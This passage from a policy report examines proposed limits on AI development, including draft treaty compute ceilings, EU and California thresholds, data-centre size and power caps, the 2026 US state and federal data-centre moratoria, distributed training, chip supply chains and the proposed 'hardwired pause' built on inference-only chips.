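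A higher ceiling would be easier to monitor, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more conspicuous than one of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000. MIRI gave this argument little weight. Its thresholds do fit the draft's rule for small clusters, which would leave those of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. The largest such cluster would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Hobbyists are therefore unlikely to cross the lower threshold by accident, and models of that size have so far appeared harmless.

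The right limit also depends on what it is meant to prevent. Someone worried about jobs might want a limit so low that no new model surpasses existing ones. MIRI mainly wants to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous systems, which it hopes are some way beyond the current frontier. Because it can't tell how far beyond, it recommends a limit below the frontier as a precaution.

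These arguments support a low ceiling, but not 10²⁴ FLOP in particular. If training efficiency tripled each year, a run at a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would be equivalent after two years to an initial run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still less than a fifth of Grok 4's training compute. MIRI calls its thresholds a best guess that negotiators could change.

### Known models and the cost of a run at the limit

The next table shows how the rules would treat a new training run as large as the one that produced each of several known models. The last two columns show whether the run would cross the thresholds in the European Union's AI Act (10²⁵ FLOP) and California's SB 53 (10²⁶ FLOP). OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-120B. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is the rough calculation from the previous section.

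| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Under the draft treaty | Above EU threshold | Above California threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 6 × 10²³ | Needs approval | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited | No | No |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited | No | No |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Prohibited | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.5–4 × 10²⁷ | Prohibited | Yes | Yes |

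The treaty would prohibit new training runs much smaller than the largest so far. DeepSeek-R1 used less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute, but that is about four times the limit. Chinchilla, from 2022, is under the limit, but a developer who used the same compute with 2025 methods would get a much better model.

In its draft, MIRI estimates that a training run at the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost around a million dollars, based on the price of renting Nvidia's B200 chips in October 2025. At 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s per H100-equivalent, the run would take about 278,000 chip-hours, so a million dollars corresponds to about $3.60 an hour.

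The price covers only the chips for the run, not staff, data or earlier experiments. Even so, many universities and medium-sized companies could afford to break the limit. At the same rate, a run big enough to need approval would cost only about $10,000, so inspectors would have to deal with many organisations besides the leading AI companies.

### The 2023 treaty draft

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would require states to prohibit the civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any AI system above the ceiling. The ban has no exception for existing models, so it would have outlawed GPT-4, which MIRI names as the first model estimated to have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

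Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for limits below the current maximum. The treaty is closer to Miotti's proposal, which would ban possession of models above its ceiling, than to their own draft, which would not require anything to be scrapped. But Miotti's ban would be harder to verify than the scrapping of a battleship, which an inspector can see, because a state cannot show that nobody has kept a copy of a model's weights. The ban might have been practical if developers had kept the weights private, but dozens of models are above the ceiling and many are freely available, so it would be very hard to enforce.

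The two drafts also set different rules below the ceiling. Miotti's regulated band starts at 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of MIRI's threshold. Anyone who develops or uses a system in that band would have to show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. Each state would regulate its own developers, and none would need permission from the US or Chinese government.

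Miotti's treaty would also ban AGI and superintelligence, however little compute they took. Scher and colleagues would prohibit developing superintelligence by any means, and would presume that anyone who trains above their limits without permission is trying to build it. Such a clause would make a breakthrough below the compute limit illegal, but it would do little to help inspectors detect one, since they would have no large training run to look for.

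States would review Miotti's ceiling at least once a year and could lower it as methods improved. An international agency could lift the ceiling only with compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

### Thresholds in existing law

Existing laws also use compute thresholds, but they allow training runs that exceed them. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Commission can amend the threshold as algorithms and chips improve.

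A developer can contest the classification (*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a 2025 law-firm summary from Technology's Legal Edge). The EU also uses a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, to help decide whether a model that generates language or images counts as general-purpose AI (European Commission, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). Providers of general-purpose models have lighter duties, including complying with copyright law.

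California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires large developers of these models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order had set the first compute threshold for AI, but President Trump revoked it. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53.

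The legal thresholds are 10 and 100 times higher than the treaty ceiling, although crossing them has milder consequences. Lawmakers use them to pick out the few models that might be dangerous without burdening small companies and universities. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, argues that a compute threshold should only be a filter that triggers further scrutiny. A developer that crosses the EU threshold with a harmless model must do extra paperwork and can appeal. Under the draft treaty, the same developer could not train the model without an exemption, so the treaty needs much more precise rules for counting compute.

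### What counts towards the total

No agreed standard exists for measuring training compute. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, published estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and post-training. The EU AI Act instead counts the compute used for everything intended to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. A developer could therefore be under a limit when only the final pre-training run is counted, but over it by the EU's method.

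The draft treaty applies its 10²³ FLOP ceiling to each post-training run and does not require a running total. A company could therefore put an old model through ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each, adding nearly 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would have to approve each run, however, and could refuse once they noticed the pattern.

Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, which leaves a larger gap. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete such a run in under 17 minutes, and a hundred in succession, totalling 10²⁴ FLOP, in about 28 hours. An inspector who discovered this could argue that the series was a single training run, but a treaty would do better to state that all training of the same weights counts towards one total, as the EU's cumulative count implies.

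Other rules for fine-tuning determine who is responsible for a modified model. SB 1047 would have treated a large model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. In the EU, a company that modifies another's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This threshold rises with the original model's training compute. For Grok 4 it would be about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a thousand times the draft treaty's ceiling for post-training.

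A developer can also combine models that started from the same base by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computing. A company might train ten copies of an old model on ten different subjects, each within the post-training ceiling, and merge them. The merged model would probably be worse than one trained in a single run with the same total computing, because averaging can degrade what each copy has learned. Neither treaty draft has a rule for merging, and the definition in Scher and colleagues' draft may not cover it, since averaging involves no search or learning. An obvious rule would add up the training of all the merged models and count their shared pre-training once.

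Data written by another model is harder to deal with because producing it can take so much computing. Suppose a developer wanted to train a model at the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1.8 trillion tokens, all written by an older model with two trillion weights. At about two operations per weight for each token, writing the data would take about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seven times the ceiling. The EU's method would count this computing. The draft treaty counts operations in training, and producing a dataset beforehand is inference, so the developer could probably leave it out. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its attempts during the training run, so the same kind of computing would presumably count.

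The EU's guidelines count the compute used to train the larger model toward a distilled model's total, as *Keep the Future Human* proposes, and apply the same rule to models compressed by storing their weights as shorter numbers, according to Technology's Legal Edge. If the draft treaty adopted this rule, every new model distilled from a pre-treaty frontier model would exceed 10²⁴ FLOP before its own training began. Without it, developers could keep transferring the old models' abilities into small, cheap ones. The draft leaves this to the Coalition Technical Body, which would have access to the training data for any run above 10²² FLOP and could leave methods of generating data off its list of approved techniques.

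The draft treaty judges each run separately, so a developer who abandoned a model at 8 × 10²³ FLOP could start again from scratch with a full allowance, provided inspectors approved the second run. This makes sense for a run limit because the computing spent on discarded weights does not go into the new model, although the developer may learn something from the failure. The EU's count would also seem to exclude discarded runs if PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* is right that it covers computing that contributes directly to updating the weights. But a developer might call a run a failure and later resume it from a saved copy, so inspectors would need to keep a record of abandoned weights and count the earlier computing if the developer used them again.

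The total also depends on whether the chips calculate with 8-bit, 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues count either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation counts as one operation, so developers could not lower their total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. A 32-bit operation counts as two if the conversion is proportional to the number of bits.

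Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation and gives no rule for converting other formats. Read literally, his limit would not apply to a run done entirely in 8-bit arithmetic. If four 8-bit operations counted as one 32-bit operation, the limit would allow 4 × 10²⁴ 8-bit operations, about as many operations as it took to train DeepSeek-R1.

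## A limit on the size of data centres and chip clusters

Inspectors need less information to enforce a site limit than a run limit. They have to know how many chips a site holds or how much electricity it can draw, but not what the chips are computing. If every site is small, a very large training run should take too long to be worth starting.

A ceiling on connected chips limits the combined speed of all the chips that can work on one task, usually measured in H100-equivalents. Negotiators would have to define "connected" as well as "chip", because two neighbouring halls joined by a fast cable can train a model as one cluster. A ceiling on electric power limits how many megawatts (MW) the whole site can draw, including power for cooling, storage and ordinary servers. Power is a cruder measure of computing, but it is easier to check because the electricity supplier usually knows the figure.

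Neither measure shows how the owner uses the chips. An owner of 50,000 chips could spend six months training a single model with them or answering users' questions. The size of the building is an even poorer guide, because operators pack AI servers much more densely than ordinary ones. A modest building can hold a large cluster, and an enormous one may only store films or bank records.

### The 16-chip rule

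The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a facility that the state has declared to the treaty's agency and that inspectors can monitor. Smaller sets of chips could remain outside such facilities. The threshold does not limit the size of a facility.

Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the machines can exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owner has networked them to work on a task together. Internet connections outside data centres are normally slower than 25 gigabits per second. A cluster crosses the threshold if it is faster than 16 H100s combined or has more than their total memory of 1,280 gigabytes. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would cross it if they were in one building, as would a single rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

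The number 16 is based on how long a cluster of that size would take to reach the treaty's training limits. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful FLOP/s, so they would take 7.3 days to reach the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP and 730 days to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴. A run as large as Grok 4's would take them a thousand years. Scher and colleagues conclude that the owner of an unmonitored cluster could reach the lower threshold, but that reaching the ceiling would be somewhat impractical.

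The draft sets no maximum number of chips for a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, remain privately owned, and keep running existing models while inspectors monitor the sites. The agency could even require a state to merge its sites. The owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips into someone else's data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

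The treaty would therefore probably make the average site larger. Scher and colleagues want chips consolidated because a few big sites are easier to watch, and easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement. A true limit on site size would instead spread the same chips over more sites, which would make each one less powerful but give inspectors more of them to visit.

A lower threshold would cover more hardware but be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think authorities could find a site with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but may have considerable difficulty finding sites with fewer than 100. They accept that the threshold might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents, in which case an unmonitored cluster would need four years instead of two to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. They also suggest that states could begin with the largest sites, declaring those above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10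 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30.

Another clause would let the agency restrict the speed of connections between chips in a declared facility, which comes closer to a ceiling on connected chips. With the methods of 2025, training needs far more bandwidth than inference, so chips on slow connections could run a chatbot but could not train a new one efficiently. The restriction would split a large site into many small clusters without moving any chips. It would work only as long as training needs fast connections.

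### What a power ceiling allows

The effect of a power ceiling depends on how much electricity each chip needs. Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, has run about 200,000 chips on about 300 megawatts, or about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. An H100 chip draws less than half of that, and the rest powers the other parts of the server, the network and the cooling.

A ceiling of 100 MW would allow about 67,000 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each. Together they would perform 6.7 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP/s. At that rate, a training run the size of Grok 4's, the largest in Epoch AI's records at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take about 87 days. The ceiling would have lengthened that run but not prevented it.

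Nvidia's Blackwell chips are about two and a half times as fast as an H100 and do more computing with the same electricity. If each needs 2 kilowatts, again counting its share of the rest of the site, 100 MW would support only 50,000 of them, but they would finish the same run in 46 days. The next table also covers smaller sites.

| Power ceiling | H100s | Days for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Blackwell chips | Days for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
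|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 13,000 | 434 | 10,000 | 231 |
| 50 MW | 33,000 | 174 | 25,000 | 93 |
| 100 MW | 67,000 | 87 | 50,000 | 46 |

The figure of 2 kilowatts is an assumption; at 2.5 kilowatts, the run would take 58 days instead of 46. Either way, a treaty with a fixed ceiling in megawatts would become looser with each generation of chips. To keep a Grok 4-sized run at 87 days after a switch to Blackwell, negotiators would have to lower the ceiling from 100 MW to about 53 MW.

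Even a cap set at the smallest site size in the table would be much too high to enforce a low run limit. A 20 MW site with H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft, in about 21 hours. Making the same run take a year would mean limiting the site to about 32 H100s, which would draw less than 50 kilowatts. A workshop could draw that much, so a power ceiling is useful only against runs far above 10²⁴ FLOP.

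### Data-centre moratoria in 2026

American politicians have proposed or adopted several measures similar to a site limit, in the form of moratoria that temporarily stop the building of new data centres. Most have little to do with AI safety. Residents object to data centres because they fear higher electricity bills, water shortages and pollution.

On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill with a much wider purpose. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) presents it as a pause in AI development to keep humanity safe and to protect workers, electricity customers and the environment. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would cover any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a term it does not define. It would also cover any site above 20 MW that either can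 deliver at least 20 kilowatts to one server rack or uses liquid cooling. This second test uses density to distinguish AI data centres from ordinary ones.

Existing sites could continue to operate, but their owners could not upgrade them, and construction already under way would have to stop. The moratorium would have no fixed end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, share the economic gains with workers, and protect communities from higher bills and environmental harm. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

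Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, listed in her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill was still in committee at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that made New York the first state with a moratorium on data centres. The order pauses state environmental permits for new or expanded data centres that can draw at least 50 MW (Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*). Projects with complete applications may go ahead, and the order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research (MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*).

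Hochul expects the pause to last about a year. However, the order has no fixed deadline and runs until a state agency finishes studying the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities (Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026)). The legislature had already passed a stricter bill in June, with a threshold of 20 MW (Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026)). In late November Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed it and had until the end of the year to decide (WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026)).

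Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals of grid connections for data centres in August while the grid operator audited every project waiting to connect. The audit covers power and water use, tax incentives and effects on neighbourhoods. It has no size threshold in megawatts, and the pause did not apply to sites already connected. In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

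The environmental pause lasted less than two months. The regulator returned to normal reviews on 16 November, more than three weeks before the grid operator was due to report its findings, and the first permit appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). By then, Abbott had lost his bid for re-election. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised to start a new pause after she takes office in January 2027 and keep it in place until the legislature passes stricter laws.

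New Mexico may also pause new large data centre projects. Governor-elect Deb Haaland has pledged to do so on her first day, and legislators are discussing a moratorium of perhaps 18 months while they write rules on energy costs and other matters (KRWG, *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session*, 2026). Maine's legislature passed a bill to stop permits for large data centres until November 2027. The governor vetoed it in April because it did not exempt a $550 million project in the town of Jay, and the legislature failed to override her (McGuireWoods, 2026).

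Local governments have acted more often. In March, Sanders' office counted more than 100 communities with moratoria. In October, Oakland, California, stopped new data centre approvals for 45 days and San Francisco adopted a similar measure, according to La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers*. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* finds that moratoria have succeeded mostly at the local level.

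### The effect on frontier training

None of these measures would close an operating data centre, and the largest are already far above the thresholds. By September 2026 Oracle had received six of the eight buildings at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which supplies computing to OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the power of those six at 618 MW, as Kern notes. At 2 kilowatts per Blackwell chip, that is enough for about 309,000 chips. If OpenAI used all of them for training, it could repeat a run of GPT-6 Astra's estimated size (2.5 × 10²⁷ to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP) in 37 to 60 days.

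A freeze on construction would instead slow the growth of training runs. The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year. On the same 309,000 chips, a run five times the size of Astra's would take between 187 and 300 days, and one 25 times the size between two and a half and four years. A developer limited to that one campus could manage one more fivefold increase, but a second would probably take too long. Other campuses and better training methods would allow somewhat more growth.

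The federal bill would have the strongest effect. Its ban on upgrades would presumably also stop owners from replacing old chips with faster ones, so the country's capacity would stay roughly constant and developers would have to divide it between training and inference. However, the bill would set no ceiling for existing sites, and a developer could still use a larger share of its chips to train one model.

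State measures are too narrow to do much. WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) reports that New York had 30 data centre applications pending when Governor Hochul was campaigning on her moratorium. Companies could take those projects to another state. Local moratoria would have even less effect, because a frontier developer can choose among many towns.

The Texas pause affected a state with some of the largest sites, but its scale is easy to overstate. Projects in the grid operator's queue have asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, and the state regulator expects that much of this load will never arrive. A pause on grid connections also does not affect sites that generate their own electricity, and Kern finds that the data centres companies are actually building tend to have their own power supply and a customer.

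The reasons for the moratoria also limit what they can achieve. New York's will end when the state has studied the environmental effects and written its rules. A data centre that paid for its own power and used little water could meet such rules whatever AI models were trained there. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers Hochul's order to the legislature's bill, which suggests that these companies do not think the order threatens their plans much.

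The moratoria are nevertheless popular. In an August Siena University poll, New York voters supported Hochul's by two to one. A government that wanted to limit site size for safety reasons could find allies among these voters. However, only 2% of likely voters in a Quinnipiac University poll called AI data centres their most important issue.

A national moratorium could push construction abroad. To prevent this, the Sanders bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws on AI safety, workers and the environment. Few countries would meet that condition at first, since the United States would not yet have such laws either. Most AI chips are Nvidia designs, so the ban could slow construction in much of the world.

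Some data centre construction would probably still move abroad under the export ban, though less than under a moratorium without export controls. Chips already abroad would remain there, and China makes some AI chips of its own. Nvidia's most advanced chips are made mainly in Taiwan, so much would depend on how the Commerce Department applied the ban to goods that never pass through the United States. China would be best placed to continue building.

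### Training across several sites

A site limit relies on it being hard to use chips in different places for one training run, since the chips normally have to share their results after every step. A model with two trillion weights takes up four terabytes. Sending it once at 25 gigabits per second, the bandwidth in Scher and colleagues' definition, would take over 21 minutes, whereas a whole training step inside a data centre usually takes less than a minute.

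Large companies have much faster links between their own data centres. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, on chips at several sites. According to its technical report, the company's network was fast enough for the usual method of training. Epoch AI estimates that the training run used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Google did not publish how much efficiency it lost because of the distance between sites.

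Researchers have also developed training methods that need less communication, because each site works for longer before sharing its results. The start-up Prime Intellect used one in 2024 to train a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, or about 6 × 10²² FLOP. According to its *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, the chips spent 96% of their time computing when all of them were in the United States, and 83% when they were spread over three continents.

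*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a larger training run over the ordinary internet and claims it is the largest of its kind. The chips were computing about 94% of the time. The model has 72 billion weights and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, so the run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is close to half of Scher and colleagues' ceiling but only about a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute.

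These percentages count only the time chips spent waiting. A model may also learn less from each operation when its sites share results less often, so the total loss of efficiency is probably higher. Nobody has published a run of this kind at the scale of today's frontier models, and efficiency losses that are small at 10²³ FLOP might be larger at 10²⁷ FLOP.

Still, a site limit would do little to slow training if spreading a run across sites caused only a moderate loss of efficiency. If a treaty allowed 10,000 H100-equivalents per site, a developer with ten permitted sites could use 100,000. If the distance between sites reduced their efficiency by 10%, they would need 129 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, 13 days longer than on a single cluster of the same size.

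Negotiators could respond by counting linked sites as one. Scher and colleagues' definition does this by covering chips that their owner has networked to work together, wherever they are. The Sanders bill counts "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" under common control, but does not specify whether a data cable counts as a connection. New York's 50 MW threshold applies to each data centre.

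Clusters too small to require monitoring are a harder problem. *The Closing Window* regards distributed training as one of the main ways someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on them, and suggests that a ceiling on their memory might be enough to prevent this. In the common methods of distributed training, every site must hold a complete copy of the model and the numbers the training program uses to adjust it, which together take about 16 bytes per weight. The 1,280 gigabytes in Scher and colleagues' draft would therefore hold a model of at most 80 billion weights, whereas the best size for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is about 91 billion by the loss formula.

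A memory ceiling has the advantage of limiting a model's size however many clusters train it. But it does not limit how long a smaller model trains, and small models have improved quickly. If the ceiling proved insufficient, *The Closing Window* suggests lowering the maximum size of unmonitored clusters, which would make the monitoring more intrusive. Internet providers could also look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, though a skilled adversary might evade detection. Alternatively, intelligence agencies could search directly for training spread across clusters.

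The same paper would restrict research into distributed training, as Scher and colleagues would restrict research that endangers verification. A limit on the size of each site makes such a restriction more necessary and also more burdensome for industry. Companies already want to train models across several data centres because few places can supply enough power for the largest clusters, and the limit would give every developer with several sites another reason to improve distributed training methods.

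## A limit on the world's stock of AI chips

Developers can get round a site limit by linking several sites, but not a stock limit, because it caps the world's total number of AI chips. A stock limit therefore restricts everything developers do with their chips, including experiments and inference. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argues in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026) that a moratorium on data centres is not enough and that governments should target the chips themselves. He belongs to the group behind the "hardwired pause", the most detailed recent plan for doing so.

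### Ways to cap the total

The stock of chips changes from year to year by a simple rule:

**next year's stock = this year's stock + new chips − retired chips**

A treaty could set a quota for new chips, halt production so that the stock shrinks as chips wear out, or require owners to retire old chips early. The hardwired pause would instead change the kind of chip made, so that the world could keep adding capacity to run AI models but not to train them.

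A quota would have to count H100-equivalents, because a limit on the number of chips would become looser with each faster generation.

AI chip production is now so large that even a generous quota would be a sharp change. David Feith, in an analysis for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate that US production in 2026 will be equivalent to about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips. "US production" presumably means chips designed in the US, since most are made in Taiwan. The B300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so at two and a half H100-equivalents per chip, the total is roughly 17 million H100-equivalents.

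### Why the total matters as well as the largest run

Before a large training run, a company's researchers test new methods on many smaller models. Much algorithmic progress comes from these experiments, and a limit on the size of training runs would still allow most of them. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP. At the rate assumed throughout, 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s per H100-equivalent in 8-bit arithmetic, a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of that size every 2.8 hours, or more than 3,000 times a year. The draft would require inspectors to approve each run, but a treaty with only a ceiling would allow them all.

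Experiments use a large share of an AI laboratory's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on inference. Most of the research and development money went to experiments, trial runs and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models.

The balance has probably shifted since then as more people use AI. UBS's *What tighter US frontier model rules could mean for the AI trade* puts training at about half of all demand for AI computing. The bank's figure is a rough estimate for investors and covers the whole industry, so it isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's figures for one company.

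Under a stock limit, every experiment takes chips away from some other use. A company could still give up inference revenue to do more research, so the limit would slow experiments without ending them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a more direct stopgap, in which the US government could require companies to use all their compute on inference for outside customers. This would not limit the number of chips, but inspectors would have to know what the chips were being used for.

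### The supply chain for AI chips

Governments could cap production because few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs its chips, but other firms manufacture them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. It prints their circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to draw extremely small features.

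Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Each weighs about 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* from If Anyone Builds It. One shipment fills containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to a Mint article by three people who proposed the hardwired pause. ASML buys its mirrors from a single German optics firm, Zeiss.

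An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked close to the processor so that data can move between them quickly. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists only three producers: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. TSMC then joins the memory to the processor in a step called advanced packaging, which no other company does at a comparable scale or yield.

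A halt would therefore involve only a handful of factories and suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* treats it as feasible in the worst case and would stop production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. Koopmanschap and Barten also think that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. Governments might be able to stop some machines remotely. The campaign group PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* notes that EUV machines have remote kill switches, mostly in case of an invasion of Taiwan.

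Even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to rebuild this supply chain, according to If Anyone Builds It. A country that already has part of the chain could do it faster, and China has the strongest reason to try.

### China's chip production and installed capacity

Export controls prevent Chinese chipmakers from buying EUV machines. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, instead uses an older type of lithography called deep ultraviolet. PauseAI cites a June 2024 report that SMIC could make advanced "5-nanometre" chips this way, although many chips on each wafer were faulty. William Fithian, the Berkeley statistician who co-wrote the hardwired pause, told Nautilus that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs other components from abroad.

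China still produces far less AI computing power than the United States. Huawei, its main AI chip designer, will probably make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, or about 1–2% of US production. Feith reports that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the difference could reach 17 times by 2027.

Even this output would matter under a pause, however, because it amounts to 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. If all of them were used to train one model at the efficiency assumed throughout, they could repeat a training run of GPT-6 Astra's estimated size in 72 to 299 days. Closing TSMC's production lines without a Chinese commitment would therefore slow China's developers but probably not keep them from reaching the current frontier.

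China also imports chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) estimates that American policy would allow Chinese buyers to purchase just under a million Nvidia H200s. This is more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but about the same arithmetic speed, so these sales could add nearly a million H100-equivalents.

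Installed capacity is harder to estimate than production because owners rarely publish what they have. In March 2025, about three quarters of the computing power in Epoch AI's records of AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15% was in China, but the records covered only a small part of the world's total. Fithian told Nautilus in autumn 2026 that all of China had less hardware than OpenAI. Imports could change this comparison, since a million H200s would exceed the capacity of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, which has enough power for roughly 770,000 H100-equivalents, though OpenAI also uses other sites.

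### The hardwired pause

Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and their colleagues published the hardwired pause as a working paper in early October 2026. They propose stopping the training of new frontier models for about ten years. Companies would stop making chips that can train such models and would instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones.

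Chipmakers would need time to produce the new chips in quantity, so governments would also have to control the old ones, beginning with a census. Fithian expects the census to work because AI chips are expensive and leave records when companies make them, sell them and deduct them from their taxes. An American business that hid a $10 million purchase from the tax authorities would lose a large deduction. Krueger writes that the group's analysis suggests governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips.

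The registered chips could continue to run existing models while inspectors checked that nobody was using them for training. As production of inference-only chips increased, owners would phase out the registered ones. Scientists might keep access to some of the old chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where they would declare their work and do it openly.

The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other has stopped, but not that they trust each other. Holliday told Nautilus that the United States could pause alone for a while and that this might interest China in joining, but the full ten years would need both countries. If one of them refused, the countries that control the supply chain could slow that country down considerably. Fithian thinks that imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than reaching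 an agreement with it.

In Mint, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen argue that the United States and China could both have lasting reasons to comply, because each would know that cheating might end the agreement and make it lose more later than it gained at first. They acknowledge that leaders in Washington and Beijing may lack the patience this requires. Holliday told Nautilus that political willingness may be the hardest part of the plan, though he thinks further AI-related disruption could change it quickly.

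### Designing a chip that cannot train

Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers. During training, the chips must also work backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, then store the new weights and share results across the cluster. According to Holliday, an inference-only chip restricts the operations that training needs. Engineers could do this in several ways, some easier to defeat than others.

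One approach would be to give the chip little arithmetic power. When a model generates an answer, the chip reads the model's weights from memory for each new token but does few calculations with them. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) finds that the arithmetic units of a general-purpose AI chip (a GPU) run at less than 10% of capacity during this work. A chip with plenty of memory and much less arithmetic power could therefore generate answers well but would train models very slowly.

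However, a model also has to read the user's prompt. It processes all the prompt's tokens together, which takes a lot of arithmetic. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes how manufacturers have begun to separate the two jobs. Nvidia and AMD now pair their GPUs, which read the prompts, with different chips that write the answers. Those GPUs can also train models, so a treaty that allowed them would leave many training-capable chips in use. Banning them would make long prompts slower or more expensive to process.

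Manufacturers could instead build a digital lock into a powerful chip so that it runs only approved models. Such a chip could process prompts quickly, but its security would depend on the lock, which a government with thousands of the chips might have years to break. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that policy proposals rely on hardware mechanisms that engineers have largely not examined.

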